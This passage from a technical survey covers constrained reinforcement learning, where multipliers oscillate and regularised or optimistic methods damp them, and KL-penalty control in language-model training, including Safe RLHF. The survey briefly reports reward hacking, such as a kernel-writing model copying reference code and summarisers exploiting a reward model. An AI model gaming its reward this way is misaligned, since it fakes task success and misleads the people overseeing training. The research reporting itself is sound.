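Strong return regret also captures the dips discussed earlier. For the policy that earns 100 while violating its limit, drops to 60 and settles at 85, each episode at 60 adds 25 to the strong return regret. An episode at 100 adds nothing, but it would subtract 15 from the weak version, which offsets part of the dip. Strong return regret also includes early episodes in which the policy has not yet learned the task, so it does not measure dips alone.

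The two kinds of strong regret are related. At the correct multiplier λ*, no policy has a higher penalised score than π*, which means that

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ λ*(J_C(π) − d).

A policy can therefore beat the best permitted return only by violating the limit, and then by at most λ* times the excess cost. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses this fact in a simpler problem, where decisions don't affect later ones. The fact implies that strong return regret is at most weak return regret plus λ* times strong constraint regret. In the robot example, λ* is 1 and the bound is exact, since strong return regret is 0 + 1 × 5,000 = 5,000. An algorithm with little total violation and low weak return regret therefore can't have many deep dips in return.

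### Regularising both updates

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, propose two ways to make the policy itself converge. The first adds curvature to both sides of the Lagrangian:

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) + τ(H(π) + ½λ²).

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when its actions are more random, and τ sets the strength of both additions. Since λ moves to make the expression small, the last term discourages large multipliers. Each update has three steps:

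1. For every state and action, compute Q, the expected future reward minus λ times the future cost, plus a bonus for randomness weighted by τ.
2. Multiply each action's probability by e^(ηQ), where η is the step size, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Keep each one above a small minimum.
3. Using the cost of the old policy, set λ to (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d), and keep it between zero and a cap.

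The entropy term makes the policy respond gradually to λ. In the driving example at λ = 1.1, the best policy never drives fast without the term, but still drives fast 27% of the time with τ = 2. Small errors in λ therefore cause moderate changes in cost instead of a jump from one extreme to the other.

The factor (1 − ητ) makes the multiplier gradually forget past violations. Its effect is easiest to see in the frictionless example with score x and limit x ≤ 1, where the policy and multiplier would otherwise circle forever. With α = 1, the rules become x' = 1 − λ and λ' = x − 1 − τλ, which combine into

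x'' + τx' + (x − 1 − τ) = 0.

Forgetting therefore adds damping of strength τ, but it also moves the resting point from 1 to 1 + τ, which is over the limit. With τ = 0.1, the swings take about seven cycles to shrink tenfold, and the policy settles at 1.1. A smaller τ would reduce the final violation but make the swings last longer.

This trade-off makes the guaranteed convergence slow. To bring return and cost within ε of their targets, Ding and colleagues choose τ proportional to ε² and η proportional to ε⁴. The number of updates then grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as many updates. The proof assumes that there is a single constraint, that the policy's expected return and cost are known exactly, and that some policy is strictly feasible, with a cost below the limit by some margin. Tightening the limit slightly during training can remove the remaining violation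 from the final policy.

### Predicting the next gradient

The second method of Ding and colleagues reduces swings by anticipating how the policy and the multiplier will move. It keeps a base version and a predicted version of each. An update works as follows:

1. Starting from the base pair, take a step with the gradients measured at the previous predicted pair. The result is the new predicted pair.
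2. Go back to the base pair and take a step with the gradients measured at the new predicted pair. The result is the new base pair.

Researchers call such methods optimistic because they trust the prediction. *ReLOAD* uses a simpler version that needs only one gradient per update. If g_t is the current gradient, the step follows

g_t + (g_t − g_(t−1)).

The term in brackets extrapolates the gradient's latest change. For the multiplier, the gradient is the violation, so an optimistic update changes λ by η times the violation plus η times the violation's latest change. This is proportional-integral control with equal gains.

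In the frictionless example, ordinary simultaneous updates spiral outwards. With a step size of 0.1, making both updates optimistic shrinks the distance from the solution to about 1/160 of its starting value over 1,000 steps. If only the multiplier's update is optimistic, the distance grows by about 5% over the same number of steps, so the pair nearly circles the solution.

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that using an optimistic update for only the policy or only the multiplier does not guarantee convergence in general. This is consistent with the success of PID control, which changes only the multiplier update, because PID control can use a larger proportional gain. An optimistic update's proportional gain equals its small integral gain, which is 0.1 in this example, while critical damping requires a proportional gain of 2.

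The optimistic method converges much faster in theory than the regularised one. Its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per update, although that factor depends on the problem and could be very close to 1. The proof requires that training can start in any state and that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often.

Ding and colleagues compared both methods with a standard primal-dual method and PID control in a simulated decision problem, using a step size of 0.1 throughout:

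| Method | Swings | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard primal-dual | persistent | violated the constraint |
| Regularised, τ = 0.08 | damped after an initial swing | met the constraint, with slightly less return than the optimistic method |
| Optimistic | almost none | met the constraint, with the highest return |
| PID control | almost none | return far below the best |

The small loss of return comes from the regularisation, which rewards randomness even where it is useless. In a one-step decision where one action is better than the other by 0.2, a policy with τ = 0.08 still picks the worse action about 8% of the time. PID control may have done poorly because its gains were unsuitable, as in other comparisons with little tuning.

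### Learning the costs during training

These two methods start from known returns and costs. An algorithm that learns in an unknown environment has to discover which actions have high costs by trying some of them, and strong regret measures the resulting harm. Methods based on linear programming already had strong regret that grew only as √T, but they require a lot of computation when there are many states. In 2020, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta asked whether Lagrangian methods could also have sublinear strong regret.

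Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a partial answer using the quadratic penalty that Platt and Barr had used to damp their system. Their algorithm begins by repeating a policy known to be strictly safe, such as a race car driving slowly in the middle of the track. Once it has learned enough about the environment, it chooses a new policy for every episode by minimising the expected task cost plus a penalty of

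(1/2η) max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))².

It then sets λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)). Both strong regrets grow only as √T, so halving the average error takes four times as many episodes.

The method needs a safe policy in advance. It also has to solve each episode's optimisation problem almost completely, which it does by solving a series of ordinary planning problems. With the step sizes and accuracies in the proof, the maximum number of planning problems per episode grows with the fifth power of the episode number, so it is 32 times as high in episode 2,000 as in episode 1,000.

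The 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues removes both requirements. Its algorithm applies the regularised updates to estimated rewards, costs and transition probabilities, and treats rarely tried actions as somewhat better than they have looked so far, to encourage exploration. Each episode needs only one small update of the policy and one of λ. The theorem covers any number of constraints, but it assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length and the existence of a strictly feasible policy. This policy doesn't have to be known, but the theorem's settings depend on how far its costs are below the limits.

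Both strong regrets then grow at most as T^(13/14), up to constants and logarithms. This was the first sublinear strong-regret guarantee for an efficient primal-dual method, but it is weak in practice because halving the average violation that the bound allows takes 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) times as many episodes.

Sublinear strong regret limits how many policies can be unsafe. If the total violation is at most B, then at most B/ε policies can exceed the limit by ε or more, and the share that can do so shrinks as training gets longer. But for a million episodes and a constant of 1, B is about 370,000, which still allows more than a third of the policies to exceed the limit by a full unit.

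#### The experiment

Müller and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the constraint conflict with the reward, because otherwise a policy could easily satisfy both. They ran each algorithm with six settings and reported the results for the best one, averaged over five runs.

The unregularised primal-dual method kept oscillating and violating its constraint, while the regularised method's oscillations shrank until it settled near the best safe policy. The unregularised method looked better by weak regret. Its weak return regret could be negative because its unsafe policies earned more than the best safe one. Because its individual policies kept oscillating, the researchers concluded that its strong regret would grow linearly, even though the curve appeared to flatten.

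Changing the learning rate made the swings faster or slower but no smaller; only stronger regularisation reduced them. The learning-rate result fits the oscillator model, because the policy and the multiplier shared one step size, so a larger step sped up the whole cycle without changing α, their relative speed.

The experiment is good evidence that errors cancel in practice, but it didn't use the theorem's settings. Those were so conservative that any benefit would have taken many more episodes to appear, so the researchers chose others by trial and error.

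### Safety margins and faster rates

A regularised policy tends to settle slightly over its limit, as the frictionless example showed. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, compensate with a safety margin that shrinks during training. In episode t, the algorithm aims for a cost of d − m_t, where m_t is proportional to t^(−1/6) apart from a logarithmic factor. The violation in that episode is then at most

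max(0, learning error + regularisation error − m_t).

Both errors shrink at least as fast as the margin. With a large enough margin, the expression stays at zero after some episode, and the total violation stops growing except for logarithmic terms. Earlier margins only had to offset the sum of all errors, so individual policies could still violate the limit.

The margin reduces return. Strong return regret grows as T^(5/6), compared with √T for some methods without last-iterate convergence, such as the one in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025). The "constant" violation can also be very large, because the proof allows the worst possible violation in every episode up to a threshold that grows with at least the ninth power of the episode length. For five-step episodes, the ninth power alone is about two million.

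Zuo and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states. The method kept violations close to zero in every episode, while the unregularised method and an earlier regularised one oscillated and accumulated violations. With a fixed limit, it earned slightly less return than the earlier regularised method. Removing the regularisation brought back severe oscillations, so the margin alone did not prevent them. The researchers had multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 to avoid excessive caution, so the results support the design more than the theorem.

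Lu and colleagues speed up last-iterate convergence when returns and costs are known. Their algorithm makes one or more policy updates for every multiplier update. The table ignores logarithmic factors and compares methods whose assumptions differ somewhat.

| Method | Policy updates for an error of ε | Factor for halving the error |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 |
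| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | 64 |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 |
| Lu and colleagues, two policy updates | 1/ε^2.75 | 7 |
| Lu and colleagues, many policy updates | 1/ε² | 4 |

The proof relies on the policy staying close to the best response to the current multiplier, λ. The algorithm therefore first trains the policy almost to completion at the starting value of λ, then changes λ in very small steps. At the end, it fixes λ and trains a policy again from the original starting point. The guarantee applies to this last policy, so it does not directly cover checkpoints saved earlier in the run.

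### Large networks, noisy costs and single episodes

Most of these proofs treat the policy as a table with a separate probability for every state and action. Ding and colleagues extend their regularised method to policies that compute scores as weighted sums of fixed features. Their proof guarantees an error of ε only if the approximation error is of order ε⁸, which for ε = 0.1 is one hundred-millionth. Lu and colleagues relax this requirement to ε⁴, or one ten-thousandth.

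*Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (2024) studies a broader class of policies, but calls the literature on last-iterate guarantees "relatively nascent". For language models, the optimistic method of Li and colleagues is guaranteed only to get near the solution. *ReLOAD* improved constrained training with deep networks in simulated control tasks, but according to Müller and colleagues (2024), its proof covers a hypothetical algorithm that can't be run efficiently.

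Some guarantees hold even when measurements are noisy, at least in small environments. Müller et al. and Zuo et al. allow random errors in measured rewards and costs, provided the measurements are correct on average. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) also allows uncertainty about the constraint limit, and one version of its algorithm uses a deliberately strict estimate of that limit. But these methods learn by counting visits to each state and action, and a large model rarely encounters exactly the same state twice. They also don't protect against systematic errors. If a learned cost model consistently fails to detect one kind of harm, a policy can have zero strong regret on the measured cost and still cause that harm.

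None of the theorems guarantees safety at every step, because the constraint limits only average cost. In an unknown environment, guaranteeing safety from the first episode requires further assumptions, because without them an unsafe action can be identified only by trying it.

A bound on strong regret also doesn't determine when the violations occur. A total violation of 5,000 could come from 500 consecutive policies that each exceed the limit by 10, or from 5,000 policies spread over the run that each exceed it by 1.

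## The KL penalty in language-model training as a feedback controller

Few of these guarantees extend to language models, but their training has the same feedback loop when an algorithm adjusts the KL coefficient β to keep the policy at a chosen distance from its reference model. Many recent training runs use a fixed β or no KL penalty, and some of these runs collapse for unrelated reasons.

### A multiplier on distance from the reference

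Suppose the aim is to maximise the average reward E[r] while keeping the KL divergence at or below a limit K. The Lagrangian is

E[r] − β(KL − K).

Here β is the multiplier and the KL divergence is the cost. At a given β, this expression has the same optimal policy as an ordinary KL penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues had a practical reason to adjust β. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target K and updated β with the rule

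e = clip((KL − K)/K, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β(1 + 0.1e).

The clip keeps the relative error e between −0.2 and 0.2. One set of runs had a target KL divergence of 8 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A divergence of 8.8 nats is 10% too high, so it raises β by 1%. Divergences of 16 and 40 nats both raise β by 2%, because the clip reduces both errors to 0.2.

If β grows by 2% per update, it doubles in about 35 updates and grows tenfold in about 116. The runs that trained models to write in a given style used 2 million episodes in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches. If β changes once per batch, it can double in about 2% of a run.

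Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller" because each change in log β is roughly proportional to the error. But this makes log β roughly equal to its starting value plus 0.1 times the sum of all past errors, which is integral control on the logarithmic scale. β can therefore overshoot, just as λ does under the basic update.

Unlike the basic update, this rule multiplies β instead of adding to it, so β can become very small but never reaches zero. The rule also adds a clip that limits how fast β can change, which prevents sudden jumps but makes the controller slow to correct a β that is far from the right value.

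"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" also describes a coarser rule, which doubles the coefficient when the divergence is well above its target and halves it when the divergence is well below. One doubling changes the coefficient as much as about 35 of the smaller updates. The rule also uses the divergence between the policies before and after an update, so it limits the size of each step, while a penalty on divergence from the reference limits the total distance from it.

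A KL coefficient can change during training without acting as a multiplier that enforces a KL limit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on the change that earlier training made to a teacher model's token probabilities. The scale of this signal depends on the teacher, so no single coefficient suits every pair of models. The paper's controller adjusts the coefficient according to the sign of the average signal and has no target for the divergence.

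### How β changes the best policy

For a fixed β, a formula gives the policy with the highest penalised reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reference policy supplies the starting probabilities, and the reward multiplies the odds of good answers. The smaller β is, the larger this effect.

Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 1% of the time, and a correct answer earns 0.5 more reward than any other. The odds of a correct answer start at 1 to 99, and the reward multiplies them by e^(0.5/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 148, which gives a probability of 60%. At β = 0.2 the factor is about 12, which gives a probability of 11%.

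| β | Probability of a correct answer | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 4.56 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.15 | 22% | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 11% | 0.17 |
| 0.40 | 3% | 0.02 |

Doubling β can therefore remove most of a newly learned skill, even if training works perfectly. The loss persists for as long as β stays high, and it grows as the policy adjusts down to 11%.

The formula gives the policy that training approaches at a given β, but not how quickly it gets there. After β doubles, the policy may need many updates to fall from 60% to 11%, and β can change again in the meantime. A temporary loss occurs if β rises above its final value and stays there long enough for the policy to respond.

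As with λ, the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, so a coefficient of 0.1 can be a strong penalty in one experiment and a weak one in another.

### An overshoot in the example

The delay can cause a dip even in this small example. Let w be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of a correct answer above their reference value. The formula says that the best policy at a given β has w = 0.5/β. A simple learning rule that moves towards this value is

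w ← w + 0.1(0.5 − βw).

Suppose the target divergence is 1 nat. The policy can hold this target at β = 0.125, where it answers correctly 36% of the time. Let training start at the reference policy with β = 0.1, and let β follow the rule of Ziegler and colleagues. The run then goes approximately like this:

| Update | β | KL divergence | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 1% |
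| 87 | 0.017 | 0.80 | 31% |
| 175 | 0.079 | 3.4 | 84% |
| 236 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 41% |
| 270 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 20% |

At the start, the policy is identical to its reference, so its divergence is far below the target. The controller lowers β by 2% per update, and by the time the divergence nears 1 nat, β has fallen by 83%. The penalty is then too weak to keep the divergence from rising well past the target. β climbs for about 140 updates and reaches more than twice the value needed. The probability of a correct answer falls to 20% before it recovers.

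The temporary loss is the 16 points between 20% and 36%. The rest of the fall, from 84% to 36%, is needed to meet the KL target. The next peak is just under 50%, so the swings shrink. The KL penalty damps them because the term βw pulls harder the further the policy has moved.

With β fixed at 0.125, the probability would rise to 36% without a dip. An engineer who doesn't know the right value in advance could leave β unchanged until the divergence first reaches its target, which would prevent the long initial decline. A proportional term would also help, as it does for λ.

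This example has only two outcomes and a perfectly accurate reward. With a flawed reward, part of the fall from the peak could be an improvement.

### Evidence from runs with an adaptive β

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) report the closest published case in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*. They used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter model on conversations that people had labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, with the controller of Ziegler and colleagues and a starting β of 0.05. Midway through the run, the reward began to fall. They attribute the fall to the KL term, which grew and dominated the reward because the policy had moved so far from its reference. Without a KL penalty, the same model reached a higher reward and a much larger divergence.

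This looks like the first half of a dip, but Zhu and colleagues do not describe a recovery. They plot the reward and the divergence, but not β. The KL term is β times the divergence, so it can grow even if β stays the same. For example, the term quadruples if the divergence rises from 5 to 20 nats. Their explanation is therefore compatible with an overshoot in β but does not show that one occurred.

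The case is weaker still because the comparison used one random seed and the researchers also observed instability without the controller. The score came from the reward model used in training, so its fall does not prove that the answers got worse.

Zhu and colleagues ran PPO with three seeds per model size and found that it was more stable in larger models. But they used smaller batches for larger models, with 8 examples at 125 million parameters, 2 at 1 billion and 1 at 6 billion. They suggest that the greater stability may come from the smaller batches or from the larger models' ability to earn more reward with less divergence.

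The paper's own method uses a fixed KL coefficient instead of an adaptive one. It defines a target policy using the formula for the best policy, but replaces rewards with estimated advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. Training minimises the squared difference between the policy's log-probabilities and the target's. This method was less prone to sudden drops, but it changed the loss function as well as removing the controller, so it's unclear from the comparison which change helped.

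An adaptive β does not always keep the divergence as low as researchers want. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), the researchers trained a model to write in several styles at once, using an adaptive coefficient that started between 0.2 and 0.4. They discarded any run that ended with a divergence above 20, because in their experience a larger divergence went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. This makes sense when the goal is a good final model, but it removes the runs in which the controller worked worst, so the remaining runs make the controller look more effective than it is.

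*Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) provides the best evidence that a controller can work. Pixelis is an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos using tools, for example to zoom in or read text. It keeps learning while in use, without labelled answers. It samples several attempts at each question, treats their consensus as the correct answer and trains on attempts that reached it. A PID controller adjusts β to keep the average divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20 nats.

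Over 8,000 updates, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5%. The median divergence was about 0.16, and 95% of the measurements were below about 0.19. Without KL control, the divergence rose above 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. So feedback on β can keep the divergence within a narrow band while a model improves. A well-chosen fixed β might also have prevented the collapse, so the comparison does not show that PID control was necessary. Zhou also warns that the model may adapt too little or oscillate when its inputs change abruptly.

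The band of 0.10 to 0.20 is per token, whereas Ziegler and colleagues applied their 8-nat target to a whole continuation of 24 tokens, which is about 0.33 nats per token. A divergence of 8 nats per token would be a very large change, so comparisons between papers need to use the same unit.

None of these experiments shows a full dip, in which β rises past its final value while task performance falls and then recovers. To document one, a researcher would have to record β, the divergence, and an independent measure of quality. Restarting the run from a checkpoint just before the fall, with β held constant, would then show whether the rise in β caused it.

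### Faulty gradients at a fixed β

Most recent evidence on KL penalties comes from runs with a fixed coefficient β. The analogy with an oscillating multiplier does not apply to these runs, because a fixed coefficient cannot accumulate past errors or overshoot. Training can still become unstable if the algorithm computes the penalty's gradient incorrectly.

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible text, which is far too large to compute. Algorithms estimate it from texts that the policy has written. For each token, let ρ = π_ref/π be the reference policy's probability divided by the current policy's. Two common estimators are

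K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

Both estimators have the correct average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. PPO usually subtracts the estimate from the reward and treats it as a plain number. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt instead of training a critic, popularised the alternative of adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating it directly.

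Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that an estimator with the correct average can still produce the wrong gradient. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics problems, with β fixed at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
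| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | incorrect | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | correct for a different divergence | stable |

When K1 is in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average. Its gradients cancel when averaged over the policy's own samples, because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1 and raising some lowers others. In a finite batch, the gradients cancel only approximately, which leaves noise that grows with β. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. For Qwen, a figure caption lists 0.1 and 1 as unstable, but the main text describes 0.1 as stable.

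K3 in the reward does more damage because it can push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the reference policy gives a token a probability of 10%, but the current policy has reduced it to 0.1%. Then ρ = 100, K1 is −4.6 and K3 is 94.4. The algorithm subtracts β times the estimate from the reward. If β = 0.1, K1 adds 0.46 to the reward when the policy produces this token, which encourages the policy to return to the reference. K3 subtracts 9.4, which makes the token even rarer. The next time the policy produces it, ρ is larger, and so is the penalty. With K3 in the reward, both models collapsed at least partly at every β.

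Training with K3 in the loss was stable even though K3's gradient is also wrong for the intended divergence. Shah and colleagues explain that this gradient is correct for the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy, computed one token at a time, so it still pulls the policy back towards the reference.

Of the two stable options, K1 in the reward gave better results than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science tests, in relative terms. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. With both options, a smaller β gave better performance in training, so a stronger penalty caused a lasting reduction in performance.

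An adaptive β could make these failures worse, although Shah and colleagues did not test this. With K1 in the loss, raising β does not reduce the divergence. If the divergence stayed more than 20% above its target, Ziegler and colleagues' controller would double β every 35 updates, or increase it about a thousandfold in 350 updates. This windup would only add noise. A broken penalty could therefore be mistaken for a badly tuned controller, and changing the controller's gain would not fix it.

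### Collapse on outdated samples

Instability can also come from the data. Many systems save time by training asynchronously, with some processors generating answers while others update the model, so the answers come from an older version of the policy. To correct for this, the algorithm gives each answer an importance weight, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. These weights can differ enormously for long answers, because each weight is the product of the ratios for all the tokens.

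In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a KL penalty prevents the resulting collapses. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2-1.5B on school mathematics problems, using answers generated up to 12 updates earlier. They capped the importance weights and added a KL penalty with β = 0.001 to the reward. Training still collapsed, and the best accuracy before the collapse was lower than without the penalty.

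They trace such collapses to a fall in the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the importance weight of each answer. If all 64 answers in a batch have the same weight, the effective sample size is 64. If one has a weight of 8 and the others have weights of 0.1, it is about 3, so a single answer largely determines the update. In the collapses that the researchers examined, the effective sample size fell first. The divergence between the old and new policies then rose sharply, and accuracy dropped.

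The KL penalty measures a different divergence, the policy's distance from a fixed reference. A policy can be close to its reference and still differ too much from the version that generated the training data. Huang and colleagues addressed this by reducing the learning rate when the effective sample size fell and by choosing a reward baseline that reduced noise. With these changes and no KL penalty, a larger model trained stably on answers up to 128 updates old.

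Shah and colleagues had more success with a KL penalty in asynchronous training. They trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, with β = 0.005. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised training that was unstable without a penalty. Their coefficient was five times that of Huang and colleagues, and the models, tasks and algorithms also differed. Huang and colleagues had deliberately tested a worst case, using hardware that produces larger numerical discrepancies between generating and training. The two results are compatible because a KL penalty can help with outdated data without reliably preventing collapse.

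### Slower learning and runs without a KL penalty

A KL penalty can slow learning without making it more stable. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. They rewarded the model for correct and fast code and let it revise its work over several turns. After long training, it began to produce repetitive nonsense, first in the last turn and then in earlier ones.

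The model's opening words gave an early sign of this. The original model always began its reasoning with "Okay,", but the trained model started to use odd variants such as "Okay Amigos". These became more common from about step 48, and the nonsense appeared about 15 steps later.

KL penalties with β = 0.001 and β = 0.01 did not make the model more stable. Limiting the size of each gradient and accounting for answer length differently in the loss delayed the nonsense until step 100. With β = 0.001, the reward levelled off but did not dip, while without a penalty it kept rising. The reward also levelled off in an earlier experiment without a KL penalty, after 50 steps, when the model had only one turn for each task. Baronio and colleagues think this happened because the model could not correct small mistakes that made its code fail.

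Removing the KL penalty prevents capability dips caused by a rising β, but it also removes a protection against flawed rewards. The programs in the kernel experiment either worked or failed, yet the model still cheated, for example by copying the reference code. A learned reward model is usually easier to exploit than a pass-or-fail check. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human raters gave the best scores to models trained with β around 0.01 or 0.02, while models trained with β = 0 or β = 2 did poorly.

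*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) tested an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The bonus rewards varied text without comparing it to a reference. The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and were trained to summarise posts. At a learning rate of one millionth, all three soon learned to exploit the reward model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at a twentieth of that rate and ended up no better than before training. Training remained stable with a KL penalty.

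At a tenth of the original learning rate, the smallest model improved steadily with the entropy bonus, but it did about as well without it. The lower learning rate, rather than the bonus, seems to have kept it stable. Çağatan and Akgün used single runs, so they can't explain why the middle-sized model did worst. Still, these models got worse because nothing kept them close to the reference, which is a reason not to treat every fall in quality as a sign of too much constraint pressure.

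### Scheduled coefficients and moving references

An engineer can also change β on a fixed schedule. In the example with the correct answer, raising β gradually from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the best policy's success rate from 60% to 11%. A schedule involves no feedback, so this loss would not be an overshoot. It would last until the schedule lowered β again, and anyone who knew the schedule could easily predict the timing.

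Another option is to replace the reference policy with the current policy during training, which resets the divergence to zero. In the example, a policy trained at β = 0.2 reaches a success rate of 11%. If it becomes the new reference, the best policy reaches 60%, and after another reset, 95%. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, so two full rounds at β = 0.2 have the same result as one at β = 0.1. Resets therefore weaken the constraint over a run, even though β stays the same.

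A reset should normally raise the return, but it could also cause a later dip. The divergence would suddenly be far below its target, as at the start of training, so an adaptive β would fall for many updates and the policy could overshoot, as it did in the simulation. A critic that includes the KL penalty in its predictions would also be wrong just after the reset. Both effects are inferred from the mechanism. Shah and colleagues cite a measured benefit from earlier work by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which regular resets closed the performance gap between asynchronous training with and without a KL penalty.

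Pixelis replaces sudden resets with a reference that moves continuously. While the model learns in use, its reference is a running average that combines 99% of the previous average with 1% of the current policy. If the policy moves steadily in one direction, the average lags about 100 updates behind. The divergence can then stay near 0.15 for thousands of updates while the policy moves further from its original behaviour, because the penalty limits only how fast the policy changes. Zhou's supplement also mentions a limit of 0.2 on the divergence from a fixed earlier version of the model, which would restrict the total distance. Without such a limit, a steady KL curve does not show that the model is still close to the one evaluators tested.

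## Safety constraints with learned weights in language-model training

A KL limit keeps a language model close to its starting model, which may already give harmful answers. Researchers have therefore added constraints on harmfulness itself, with a multiplier that changes during training. These runs have the same feedback loop as the robot tasks, and in at least one of them the multipliers and the scores visibly oscillated together.

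### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

In ordinary RLHF, annotators choose which of two answers is better overall. If a user asks how to commit a crime, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so annotators have to weigh helpfulness against safety. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked for separate judgements instead. Annotators marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. They then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

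The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the safety judgements train a cost model C. The cost model should give the more harmful of two answers a higher score, and it should also give harmful answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones. If y₁ is the more harmful answer and y₂ the less harmful one, its loss is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the ranking. The other two place the boundary between safe and harmful at zero, which gives a cost limit a clear meaning. Without them, a cost model labelled only 55.4% of answers correctly, compared with 95.6% for the full version in the first training round.

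Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, Dai and colleagues constrained the average:

J_C = E[C] + d ≤ 0.

As in the robot tasks, a limit on the average allows some individual violations. A positive d adds a safety margin, so with d = 3 the average cost must be −3 or lower.

### A multiplier that speeds up as it grows

After each policy update, the algorithm changes the multiplier by the rule

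ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C,

using a moving average of recent costs to estimate J_C. The logarithm keeps λ positive. The extra factor λ appears because the rule follows the gradient of λJ_C with respect to ln λ, and it makes the multiplier much more responsive when it is already large.

Suppose α = 0.01. If λ is 5 and the cost is two units under its limit, one update lowers λ by about 0.48. If λ is 0.5 and the cost is two units over its limit, one update raises λ by only 0.005. The size of each change is roughly proportional to λ², so when λ is ten times larger, it changes about a hundred times as fast.

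For small steps, the rule is equivalent to

1/λ = 1/λ₀ − α × (accumulated violation),

where λ₀ is the starting value. This is still integral control, but it acts on 1/λ. With a constant violation of two units, λ rises from 1 to 5 in about 40 updates. If the cost then stays two units under the limit, λ returns to 1 in another 40 updates but needs 200 more to reach 0.2. After a long safe period, a new violation could therefore persist for some time before the penalty becomes strong again. In the other direction, λ grows without bound as the accumulated violation approaches 1/(αλ₀), so the cost has to come down well before then.

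The settings changed between the three training rounds:

| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | α | Accumulated violation at which λ diverges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 50 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 25 |

The last column follows from the formula. A model that stayed three units over its limit would reach that point after about 33 updates in round 1 but 8 in round 3. The later rounds therefore had both a faster multiplier and a stricter limit, and the oscillator model predicts that this combination causes deeper dips if training starts in violation.

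#### What else a rising λ changes

Like Stooke and colleagues, Dai and colleagues divide the reinforcement-learning part of the policy's gradient by 1 + λ. They also include the KL penalty in both the reward and the cost. Apart from the effects of clipping, the policy then maximises

(R − λC)/(1 + λ) − β × KL.

The KL coefficient β stays at 0.1 as the safety multiplier λ changes, but the weight on reward falls from 1 to 1/6 when λ rises from 0 to 5. The KL penalty therefore becomes six times as strong relative to the reward, so raising λ also pulls the model towards its reference policy.

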